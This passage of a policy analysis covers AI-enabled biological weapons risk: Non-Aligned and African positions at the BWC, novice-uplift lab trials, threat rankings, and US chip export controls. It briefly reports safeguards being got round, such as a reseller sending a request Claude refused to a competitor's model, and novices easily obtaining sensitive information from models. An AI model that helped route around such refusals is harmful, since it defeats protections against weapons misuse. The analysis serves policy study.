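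The Dialogue's strengths are its size and breadth. Organisers received more than 150 written submissions, and speakers at the final plenary said the UN's advantage lay in its legitimacy and inclusivity, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. But governments meet there for at most two days a year to discuss and share practices, not to negotiate binding rules. Taking part lets Nepal state its views but gives it no power over frontier AI developers.

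### Whether the threat can wait

Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that "the dangers are real and imminent", The Indian Express reported. If he is right, the demand for fair institutions has a serious drawback, because negotiations can take years while frontier models change within months. The BWC protocol talks lasted seven years and failed, and the Working Group had been negotiating for almost four by August 2026. An engineered disease could also spread to countries whose diplomats had been left out of making the rules. On this view, governments that can act should act now and settle questions of representation later.

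The usual argument for giving these states a share in making the rules is that states carry out rules they helped to write. The record of Security Council Resolution 1540 gives this some support. Two years after its adoption, about a third of UN members had not filed even a first report on what they had done to carry it out, and most of these were in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. But many of those governments had few officials to spare for the task, and they might have been just as late in reporting on rules they had helped to write.

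The BWC's record is evidence against the claim that governments will follow rules they helped write. Its parties agreed by consensus to exchange yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks, but in a typical recent year little more than half have done so. Far fewer report on cooperation under Article X, which developing states wanted. A share in writing a rule may make governments more willing to follow it, but they also need staff, money and a reason to make the effort.

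The importance of wide participation also depends on the rule. A requirement to test frontier models would apply at first to a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and those two governments could enforce it without help from countries such as Niger or Nepal. Rules on laboratories, sales of genetic material or spotting unusual outbreaks would need many more governments to take part, because a buyer refused in one country can try another. Open models make this distinction less clear, because the developer's home government cannot control how people abroad use them.

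Urgency is therefore a better argument for some early measures than for others. The United States and China made their arrangement on AI incidents without waiting for a universal forum, and it denies nothing to other countries. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as moving at three scales, through like-minded coalitions, the US-China deal and the UN's universal processes, where these efforts might eventually meet. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That would give India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa a place in the discussion but leave out most of the Non-Aligned Movement. Dar's charge of gatekeeping would be strongest if such a small group limited which countries could buy chips, use models or obtain laboratory equipment, and expected everyone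 else to enforce the limits.

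## Developing-country support for action on AI and biology

In August 2026, Frederico Meyer, the Working Group's Brazilian chair, cited AI-designed viruses as a reason to finish the talks. He warned delegates that "a gap may emerge" between such capabilities and the ability to understand and govern them, and said that closing it "is precisely why our work here matters". According to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), he said only ten working days remained. He also suggested that the 2027 review conference might need to put parts of the group's report into effect at once, because the next conference is not due until 2032.

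CBW Events does not record which viruses he meant. In the best-known case, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced in 2025 that they had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses do not infect people, so the result is evidence of what design tools can do but is not evidence of a new weapon.

Meyer had made a similar case about biotechnology in general in December 2025. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), which covers all of that year's meetings, quotes his complaint that the treaty's budget, about $2 million a year, "still mirrors a 20th century view of biological warfare". AI may have appealed to him partly because he could present it as both a threat and an opportunity, and a chair needs arguments that will move delegations with opposite priorities.

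The proposed science mechanism would close only part of the gap he described. CBW Events expects the mechanism's larger body, of all states parties, to meet about one day a year, while frontier AI developers release new models every few months.

### The Nairobi conference

Kenya's government has linked AI to biological weapons more openly than most. In November 2025 it hosted the first African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN's disarmament chief called it the largest ever gathering of the treaty's African members (Nakamitsu, 2025, *Opening Remarks African Conference on the Biological Weapons Convention*).

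*Kenya rallies African nations to tighten biosecurity laws* (Kamukwa, 2025) reports that Kenya urged the 49 countries present to pass stronger biosecurity laws quickly, because AI and synthetic biology were lowering the barriers to biological weapons. Shaukat Abdulrazak, the top official in Kenya's science department, spoke for Musalia Mudavadi, the foreign minister. Abdulrazak also asked for investment, and said Kenya was finalising a biosecurity bill to prepare better for a future pandemic.

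Abdulrazak's quoted remarks are about pandemics and legislation, while the sentence on AI and weapons is the reporter's paraphrase. Kenya News Agency's *Kenya hosts inaugural African convention on biological weapons* has a milder version. It reports that Mudavadi's speech listed AI among technologies that were transforming economies, health care and agriculture but created complex risks "if misused, whether intentionally or inadvertently".

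In their *Declaration by the representatives of African States Parties* (2025), African governments party to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that scientific developments were creating "unprecedented risks" that "could decrease scientific and financial barriers to the development of biological weapons". The declaration does not mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to include it and is close to the main claim of warnings about AI and biological weapons.

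At the Geneva talks that August, some delegates had wanted "technology-agnostic" text, because a decision that names one technology can soon become outdated. The African governments may have left AI out for the same reason, or because they disagreed about it or did not consider it important enough to name.

They gave local reasons for acting. They wrote that African states face threats from terrorist and criminal groups "while striving to meet pressing development priorities", and asked for more help with laboratories, disease surveillance and rapid response in countries that have both internal security problems and weak health systems. A poorly guarded laboratory is easier to steal from, and a country with little surveillance may not notice an attack until the disease has spread. Both weaknesses matter whether or not the attacker uses AI, so this case for action depends much less than Amodei's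 on how much a chatbot can help a novice.

The African governments also kept their demands under Article X. They stressed the need for effective export controls but said states should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. They claimed a right to "equitable access" to equipment, materials and technologies, and wanted the needs of recipient countries to guide cooperation. They called for a science mechanism with members from all regions and acknowledged the value of legally binding verification. A delegation could therefore share most of the companies' concern about falling barriers and still refuse to treat it separately from the treaty's older bargain, in which states give up biological weapons and gain access to technology for peaceful use.

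### Requests in Geneva

The CBW Events reports on the 2025 meetings do not attribute any remark about AI to a named developing-country delegation, but they condense weeks of speeches and may omit some remarks. They do record what several developing states wanted done about new science in general, which would include AI.

Mexico made the most specific proposal, suggesting in December 2025 that a future working group on verification should consider any relevant findings of the science mechanism. This would let findings about AI reach the negotiations. Otherwise, states could take note of them and move on. The meeting did not settle the wording, and Meyer asked Mexico, Pakistan and Russia to draft a new version together. Cuba argued that the science mechanism should review any pathogen lists that states discussed.

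Kenya had already joined Malawi, Panama, Singapore, Thailand, Uruguay and three European states in a 2023 paper on verification. Developing-country diplomats also helped design the science mechanism. Grisselle Rodríguez of Panama and Peter Babigumira Ahabwe of Uganda led the informal consultations on it with a South Korean colleague.

African delegations were among those impatient with the talks. When a procedural objection by Russia reduced the December 2025 annual meeting to formalities, Côte d'Ivoire's delegate expressed strong disappointment and asked others to be flexible. South Africa, speaking for the African states parties, warned that the lack of substantive discussion could reduce confidence in the treaty.

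### Scientists who signed or spoke

Scientists have been more explicit about AI than their governments. In July 2025, forty researchers, policy specialists and company staff signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), and NTI's website now lists 43 signatories. They wrote that advances in AI were likely to lower barriers for people who want to cause harm with biology, and thought that without adequate safeguards, attackers might be able to design agents more dangerous than those in nature "within the next few years".

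At least 11 of the 43 gave affiliations in Nigeria, India, Argentina or China.

| Country | Signatories listed in NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo, National Biotechnology Research and Development Agency; Oyewale Tomori, Redeemer's University; Ayodotun Bobadoye, Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium; Zakariyau Yusuf, Tech Governance Project |
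| India | Suryesh Namdeo, Indian Institute of Science; Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, Observer Research Foundation |
| Argentina | Maria Espona, ArgIQ |
| China | Andrew Yao, Tsinghua University; Weiwen Zhang, Tianjin University; Brian Tse, Concordia AI; Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences |

Everyone on the list signed as an individual, with affiliations given only for identification. Okolo works for a Nigerian government agency, but her signature does not commit Nigeria. The list is better evidence of concern about AI and biology among specialists outside the rich countries than of support from their governments. Anjali Gopal, an Anthropic employee, also signed.

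The statement's signatories called on governments, industry, academia and others to develop governance mechanisms and technical safeguards. They wrote that AI could drive economic development, but they did not mention the BWC or ask for technology transfer, whereas the African governments did both four months later. NTI planned an event on the statement for the August 2025 talks in Geneva, and its *A Call to Action* (2025) advertised the event as a discussion of what states, industry and civil society could do.

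At a UN trade conference in late 2023, Moroccan expert Rajae Ek Aouad was concerned that AI and biotechnology were growing rapidly in developing countries without enough regulation or oversight, according to Digital Watch's summary. She said that Morocco's industry ministry had taken on the ethical questions and that companies were moving faster than universities. She wanted companies to take part in governance, with precautions. The summary is machine-generated and probably misspells her surname, so it is not a reliable record of her exact words.

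Ek Aouad's examples were about clinical trials and public fears that AI-generated vaccines might be harmful, rather than about weapons. A government that followed her advice would develop regulators who can assess AI in medicine. They might also spot dangerous research, but their first duty would be to patients. At the same session, Hong Ping Wei, a Chinese microbiologist, argued that most of the harm people feared from AI was imaginary, though he supported precautions because the field was changing quickly.

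Geoffrey Otim, who founded the Ugandan organisation SynBio Africa, has gone further than the delegations. In UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, he proposes an AI safety framework for biological design, aligned with the BWC. States would harmonise safety filters, developers' responsibilities and audit expectations, and would limit access to tools for riskier users or uses. The framework would also help Global South regions use the safeguarded tools. It resembles developers' own safeguards more closely than anything in the Nairobi Declaration does, and it would require an institution to decide who gets access to what.

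On the same panel, Julius Cesar Trajano, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, focused on laboratories that already use AI and automation. He wanted regional centres to train Global South staff to protect genomic data and laboratory computer systems, and thought the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could help governments guard against misuse. These are modest proposals that an aid budget could fund.

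Science academies have tried out the kind of advisory body that African states want. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024), a global network of academies, ran a simulation in which experts considered AI's effects on biosecurity and on cooperation under the BWC. The participants informally endorsed the report but did not try to write recommendations, the stage where experts and governments usually start to disagree.

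Another argument for action is that countries without advanced AI still face its risks. According to NTI, a participant at an earlier meeting on AI and biology said that countries would have to spend money to gain from AI, whereas its risks "will come for free". NTI did not name the speaker or their country. The remark supports spending on defence about as much as it supports spending on access.

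### Terrorists and new technology

Developing states have been more willing to discuss terrorists' use of technology in the Security Council than AI-made weapons in Geneva. On 25 November 2026 Saudi Arabia's envoy, Fares Al-Otaibi, told the Council that terrorist organisations were a growing threat because they could use emerging technologies to build up their military capabilities. Arab News reports that he called for international vigilance, capacity building and the exchange of expertise, and wanted AI developers to provide clear information about their systems' capabilities, limits and risks. It does not report that he mentioned biological weapons.

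The Saudi government has long been interested in the subject. It gave the first $10 million for the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre in 2011. In May 2025, it and the centre held a meeting in Riyadh on terrorists' use of emerging technologies, mainly to raise money.

In September 2026 the UN Security Council marked 25 years since the 9/11 attacks. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) predicted that briefers would focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit and plan attacks. Members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over references to particular groups and new wording on technology. Such a statement needs the agreement of all 15 members, so any of the seven developing states then elected to the Council could have blocked it.

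These positions, like India's and Pakistan's remarks on non-state actors, support the general claim that terrorists will use AI, but only weakly support the claim that AI could enable biological weapons. Armed groups already use drones and online recruitment, and a government fighting such a group would reasonably deal with those first.

### Divisions within the group and within governments

The group's members differ mostly in emphasis. CBW Events noted that in August 2025 some delegations stressed new threats and others stressed cooperation, but neither side criticised the other's priorities.

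Non-Aligned members sponsored papers with rival groups of states at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) meeting in December 2025. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists the sponsors of each paper but not its subject, so it does not show which states want action on AI. Ireland submitted one paper for 50 states, including the Non-Aligned members Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Panama, Peru and Thailand. Russia submitted another for 18, including Iran, Nicaragua, Venezuela and seven African states, among them Mali and Niger. No state sponsored both papers, and no African state joined Ireland's.

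A government can also support both positions. In October 2025 Mapula (2025), a Philippine diplomat, told the General Assembly's First Committee that his country aligned itself with the statements of both ASEAN and the Non-Aligned Movement, which Indonesia delivered. In his country's own statement, he called multilateral norms against biological and other weapons "indispensable".

Differences within governments are harder to see, but governments assign the subject to different offices. Kenya's contact point for the BWC is its science commission, NACOSTI. *Africa Charts A New Path For Global Biosecurity*, in the Mount Kenya Times, credits NACOSTI with a central role in running the Nairobi conference. Its staff deal with research, while other officials negotiate the group's positions on sanctions or export controls at the UN. Kenya can therefore warn about AI in one forum and endorse a text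 centred on Article X in another, without any official having to choose between the two.

The clearest tension is over money. The Philippines said that "budget allocation is the highest form of policy implementation". CBW Events estimated that the first phase of strengthening the BWC would cost two to three times its current budget, and reported that many delegations were already struggling to get approval at home for higher contributions. South Africa's delegates said national financial rules made it difficult to make voluntary payments to a cooperation fund, though they could pay regular dues.

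### Who pays for delegates to speak

Donors help decide who can speak in Geneva. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the UK and the EU funded travel for the 33 sponsored experts at the August 2026 session. For a country with a single diplomat covering several treaties, a sponsored scientist may be the only person in the delegation who understands AI and biology. In the Nairobi Declaration, African governments asked donors to keep contributing to the sponsorship scheme. They also thanked the Global Partnership, a donor group that began under the G8, for its work on biological threats in Africa.

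Training and side meetings create similar ties. NACOSTI's *Kenya Participate in Preparatory Committee Meeting for the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) reports that Kenya's delegates met that year with the US and Canadian delegations, with VERTIC, a London non-profit that works on treaty verification, and with a UN crime research institute, and that they made joint pronouncements afterwards. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Hosts Regional Workshops on Biological Weapons Convention Compliance and Verification* (2025) describes workshops for ASEAN officials that the department ran with King's College London and a Geneva security institute. Meyer's 2025 draft text included a fellowship programme, which would extend this kind of support.

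Sponsors of biosecurity meetings look for people who work on biosecurity, and those people are more likely than trade or finance officials to think the danger is urgent. Sponsored experts will therefore tend to overstate how widely their governments share the concern. This does not make them wrong about their own laboratories, which other people can inspect.

The Nairobi Declaration is evidence against the stronger suspicion that donors write what developing countries say about AI and biology. The UN organised the conference, Nakamitsu warned delegates that it was "increasingly easier to acquire biological weapons", and Kenya raised AI from the podium, but the African governments left AI out of their text. In it, they warned against misusing Article III and supported legally binding verification, in wording that the US delegation questioned in Geneva the following August. Kenya's interest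 in scientific advice also predates the current campaign. At the 2022 meeting, before the release of ChatGPT, its delegates acknowledged a proposal for a scientific advisory committee.

Saudi Arabia needs no sponsor, and the Philippines and Kazakhstan are donors themselves, so external funding cannot explain all the support. But no published study compares what sponsored and unsponsored delegates say about AI, which would test the effect of funding directly.

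The same question will arise for the science mechanism. During the August 2025 talks, delegates considered whether experts on its smaller committee could remain independent if their travel money did not come from the dues that all states pay. Under a voluntary scheme, a few donors could determine whether a Nigerian virologist attended the committee's discussions of AI.

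## Is the novice bioterrorist the right threat to plan for?

Before such a committee could advise governments on AI, its members would have to decide which biological threat worried them most. The companies usually warn of an untrained person who makes a weapon with a chatbot's help. Security services share some of this concern. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, has warned that AI could increase the danger from biological weapons, particularly in the hands of non-state actors. Others worry more about secret state programmes, trained scientists who abuse their access to a laboratory, or ordinary epidemics.

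These critics disagree with one another. Lewis thinks the main difficulty is using a weapon, but accepts that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design. Andy Weber, an assistant secretary of defense under President Obama, sees states as the main threat. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), he says that Russia, China and North Korea "continue to develop prohibited biological weapons" and that the US must deny their researchers access to the most capable models. All three governments deny this, and published US assessments have been less certain about China than about the other two. Congo was dealing with a natural Ebola outbreak. Khotcholava wants BWC measures to also cover threats to agriculture.

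Each threat calls for different measures, and the work would fall on different countries.

| Threat | Measures that would reduce it | Who would do most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker with an AI model | Safeguards on models; checks on people who order genetic material | AI companies, suppliers and their customers |
| Trained insider | Staff vetting, secure storage, oversight of risky research | Every country with laboratories that hold dangerous agents |
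| State programme | Declarations, inspections, intelligence | All governments under a verification system; otherwise, those with strong intelligence services |
| Natural outbreak | Clinics, disease surveillance, vaccines | Countries with weak health systems, and their donors |

Weber's ranking of the threats could support the Non-Aligned group's old demand for inspections, although his own remedy is to withhold technology.

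### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on novices comes from one experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The volunteers worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the companies' safety filters, so the filters cannot explain the results.

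The tasks modeled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, so they had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet alone (6.6%). This difference is well within chance.

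The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also had a higher completion rate for almost every intermediate step the researchers recorded. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls this "a positive trend" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

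To make use of this partial progress, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 out of 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 14 would complete it with AI, and the plausible range is 7 to 26. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance and turned to it because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

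The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take more than 400 people in each group.

The trial was easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be. The participants received a laboratory and materials, did not have to combine the tasks into one project, and stopped well before anything resembling a weapon. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and no access to the models outside the sessions. The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

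The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the researchers say funders had no authority over the design. A finding of little uplift is good news for a company selling AI models but awkward if the company has also warned about them, so it is hard to say which result the Forum would have preferred.

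### Why hands-on skill is hard to pass on in text

An experienced biologist can often tell by looking whether cells are healthy and knows how to handle them without contaminating them. These skills are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey such skills better than text does. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think the models less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

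The models also made mistakes that a beginner could not easily catch. In the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong materials, so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group, it ordered the correct items no more often.

However, more than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task that specialists had expected novices to find hard without a mentor. Lack of hands-on skill therefore seems to be a bigger barrier at some steps than at others, and an attacker needs only one workable route.

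Specialists had expected the novices to do better overall. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a 12% success rate with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, though there were only 17 of them. Experts may forget how hard a skill was to learn, which is also a reason to be cautious about their warnings.

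AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. Novices with mid-2025 AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

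This study also had weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, some had experience testing AI models, and none used laboratory equipment. Still, the two studies are compatible, because a model that answers questions at expert level can make a novice much better at answering them without much improving the novice's laboratory skills.

A post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes this gap and was written by a co-author of the laboratory trial. In early 2025, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether novices could use the model's knowledge to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

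The gap could narrow if AI systems did more of the work themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the possibility that general AI agents combined with specialised biological software could do things that neither could do alone and that separate tests would miss.

### What is known about 2026 models

No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

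Newer models do score better on tests. *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, from Benchling, a company that sells laboratory software, describes a test built from changes that scientists made to get real experiments to work. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 45.7%, almost as high as GPT 5.6. The test did not involve people using the models, so it cannot show whether the models make people more capable in the lab.

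The AI companies' own evidence is mostly about trained people. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, but the assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

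Both statements come from the company that sells the models, and a written plan doesn't show what someone could achieve in a laboratory. Even so, a delegation that accepted them would have more reason to worry about a state programme or a well-funded group than about a student with a laptop.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews how the benefit of AI differs between types of attacker. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into capacity. Insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders, which makes safeguards on AI models less effective against them. States may gain relatively less because they start from a high level, but even a small improvement could matter more when added to specialist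 staff and advanced laboratories.

The companies' two thresholds reflect some of this difference, but the public warning mostly does not.

### Whom Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The users were working scientists. Several had links to military or state research, and some were studying changes that could make viruses more dangerous. Anthropic does not claim they intended harm, and it withholds the names of the countries and institutions.

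Anthropic designed its biological filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they did much less to stop experts. The filters blocked some of the work on viruses, and one researcher had to use weaker models. In the two cases about toxins, the filters let most of the work through because the researchers were studying new compounds that might become either medicines or poisons. In another case, when Claude refused a request, the operators of a platform that resold access to it sent the request to a competitor's model.

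The report does not show that scientists misuse Claude more often than beginners do. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity by users linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search would find state scientists and miss lone amateurs. Hiding one's location is not good evidence of bad intent either, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve must do it to use Claude at all, even for a vaccine project. Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

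Working scientists may not know what their research is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI company that reads one scientist's questions would have even less chance than the scientist of discovering a government's purpose.

### The record of past attacks

Known biological attacks by non-state actors have been rare and have killed few people. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella to influence a local election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died.

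The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s and is not known to have killed anyone that way. Its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, a chemical weapon. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had spent years studying anthrax at a US Army laboratory.

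State programmes were far larger. Japan's biological attacks on China during the Second World War killed at least thousands of people. The Soviet Union is not known to have used its arsenal in war, but an anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had filled weapons with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, and apartheid South Africa had a secret programme. State programmes are therefore part of the history of Non-Aligned members' own regions.

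None of these attackers was an untrained individual working alone. The Aum case supports Lewis's view that biological weapons are hard to use. But the sect's failure also fits the companies' warning, because a group with money and poor technical judgement might gain most from a patient expert adviser. Few people had the necessary skills when these attacks took place, so the record cannot show what would happen if many more acquired them. Still, based on this record, trained insiders and states are the likelier danger until someone shows that the skill barrier has fallen.

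### The steady toll of disease

The World Health Organization estimates that tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year and malaria about 600,000, with about 95% of malaria deaths in its African region. UNAIDS estimates that HIV-related causes kill about 630,000 people a year. Allowing for people counted under both tuberculosis and HIV, the three diseases together kill well over two million people a year, most of them in low- and middle-income countries. Pneumonia and diarrhoea kill many more, especially young children.

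A health minister in such a country could reasonably ask why a weapon nobody has made should take priority. A rough calculation of expected loss (an event's probability multiplied by its harm) shows how strong that objection is.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that an attack or an accident would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. If the lower figure is right and such an outbreak would kill 10 million people, about two-thirds of the WHO's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, the expected loss is 0.002 × 10 million, or 20,000 deaths a year worldwide. Malaria kills about 30 times as many people each year.

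The contrast is greater for a poor country. Niger has about 0.3% of the world's population, so its proportional share of the expected loss would be around 70 deaths a year. Even if an outbreak killed people there at five times the average rate, the figure would be about 350, compared with the roughly 35,000 people malaria kills in Niger each year.

The 0.2% also includes laboratory accidents and attacks made without AI. Novices using AI models account for only part of it, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

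The expected loss depends heavily on the assumptions. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasters gave probabilities from 0.005% to 1%, which would make the expected loss 500 to 100,000 deaths a year. If one in a hundred such outbreaks killed a billion people, that possibility alone would add another 20,000 expected deaths a year.

Averages are also a poor guide to a disaster that might happen only once. A government that spends too little on malaria this year can see the result and correct it next year, but it may not get a second chance after a pandemic. A pandemic would also increase deaths from diseases like malaria, as COVID-19 did when it disrupted malaria services in 2020. These are good reasons to spend more on preventing a catastrophe than the expected loss alone would justify, though they don't establish how much more. They apply to natural pandemics and accidents too,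 so they don't justify giving special priority to the novice with a chatbot.

Whether a measure is worth funding depends on its cost and how well it works, as well as on the size of the problem. Imagine a $10 million programme that halved the 0.2% risk for a year. On the assumptions above, it would prevent 10,000 expected deaths at $1,000 each, less than the several thousand dollars it usually costs to save a life with malaria nets. If the programme cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would prevent 20 expected deaths at $500,000 each. Advocates of AI safeguards rarely have evidence of which case is closer to the truth.

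The disease-burden argument is strongest when a measure would use a poor country's own money or trained staff. A new unit to check AI models in Niger would be hard to justify if it took people away from malaria control. The argument is much weaker against safeguards that AI companies pay for themselves, unless they also keep Niger's scientists from using the models.

### Evidence that would change the ranking

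A larger trial with current models would be the best test of the warning about novices. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine that 25% of the AI group succeeded at the core tasks, compared with 5% of the group using only the internet. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. When they imagined half the participants succeeding, it rose to 1.3%. If a major outbreak killed 10 million people, the increase from 0.3% to 0.7% would add 40,000 expected deaths a year. A trial with several hundred people in each group that again found little difference would weaken the case for making novices the first priority, though critics could still ask whether the participants had enough time and practice.

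AI companies could also publish more of what they see. Anthropic's five cases involve scientists, but nobody outside the companies knows how many apparent beginners persistently seek help with biological weapons, or how far they get. Counts from several companies, collected in the same way and independently checked, would help show whether novices are a real part of the problem.

Those who put state programmes first would need evidence of what governments are doing, which company records and uplift trials can supply only by accident. Inspections might provide it, but the BWC has none. As for trained insiders, no published laboratory trial appears to compare their work with and without AI. The reasoning of Chan and colleagues suggests that experienced biologists could do more with AI's help than beginners could.

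## Do biosecurity measures restrict developing countries' access to technology?

Most defences against AI-enabled biological weapons depend on refusing someone a chip, an instrument, a piece of DNA or an answer from an AI model, whether the most likely attacker is a novice, a trained insider or a government. Developing countries have resented such refusals for decades, and a delegation could reasonably fear that AI biosecurity will give exporters and companies another reason to refuse.

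The Non-Aligned group has always opposed rules that turn buyers away because of their country, so checks on what each customer plans to do are easier to defend. It also matters whether the people who refuse a sale are worried about biological weapons at all, or about something else, such as China's army.

| Measure | Who decides | Who faces refusal or delay | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips | US Commerce Department | Buyers in about 45 countries, and some data centres elsewhere | An appeal within the department |
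| US controls on laboratory instruments | US Commerce Department | Buyers in embargoed countries and a few others | An appeal within the department |
| Screening of DNA orders | The supplier | Customers who order worrying sequences and cannot show a legitimate use | More documents, or another supplier |
| Refusals by AI models | The developer | Anyone who asks certain questions without special access | An application for access, or another model |

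### AI chips and model weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced AI chips. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), the rule largely exempted 18 allies, barred chip sales to countries under a US arms embargo, and placed intermediate restrictions on everyone else. None of the 18 belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement or the G77. Low-volume orders, such as those from universities, would not have needed a licence, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

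The White House justified the rule partly by saying that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of the largest unpublished models. This part was closest to the AI biorisk warning, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Anthropic supported the rule. In April 2025 it asked the government to let countries in the middle group with secure data centres buy more chips, but also to lower the number that countries in the group could buy without review.

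That May, before companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration announced its withdrawal. BIS (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", which is close to what those countries would have said. But BIS did not formally repeal the rule, and in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that it was still law (Pillsbury, 2026). BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026, along with the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The only US export control on the models themselves was therefore never enforced.

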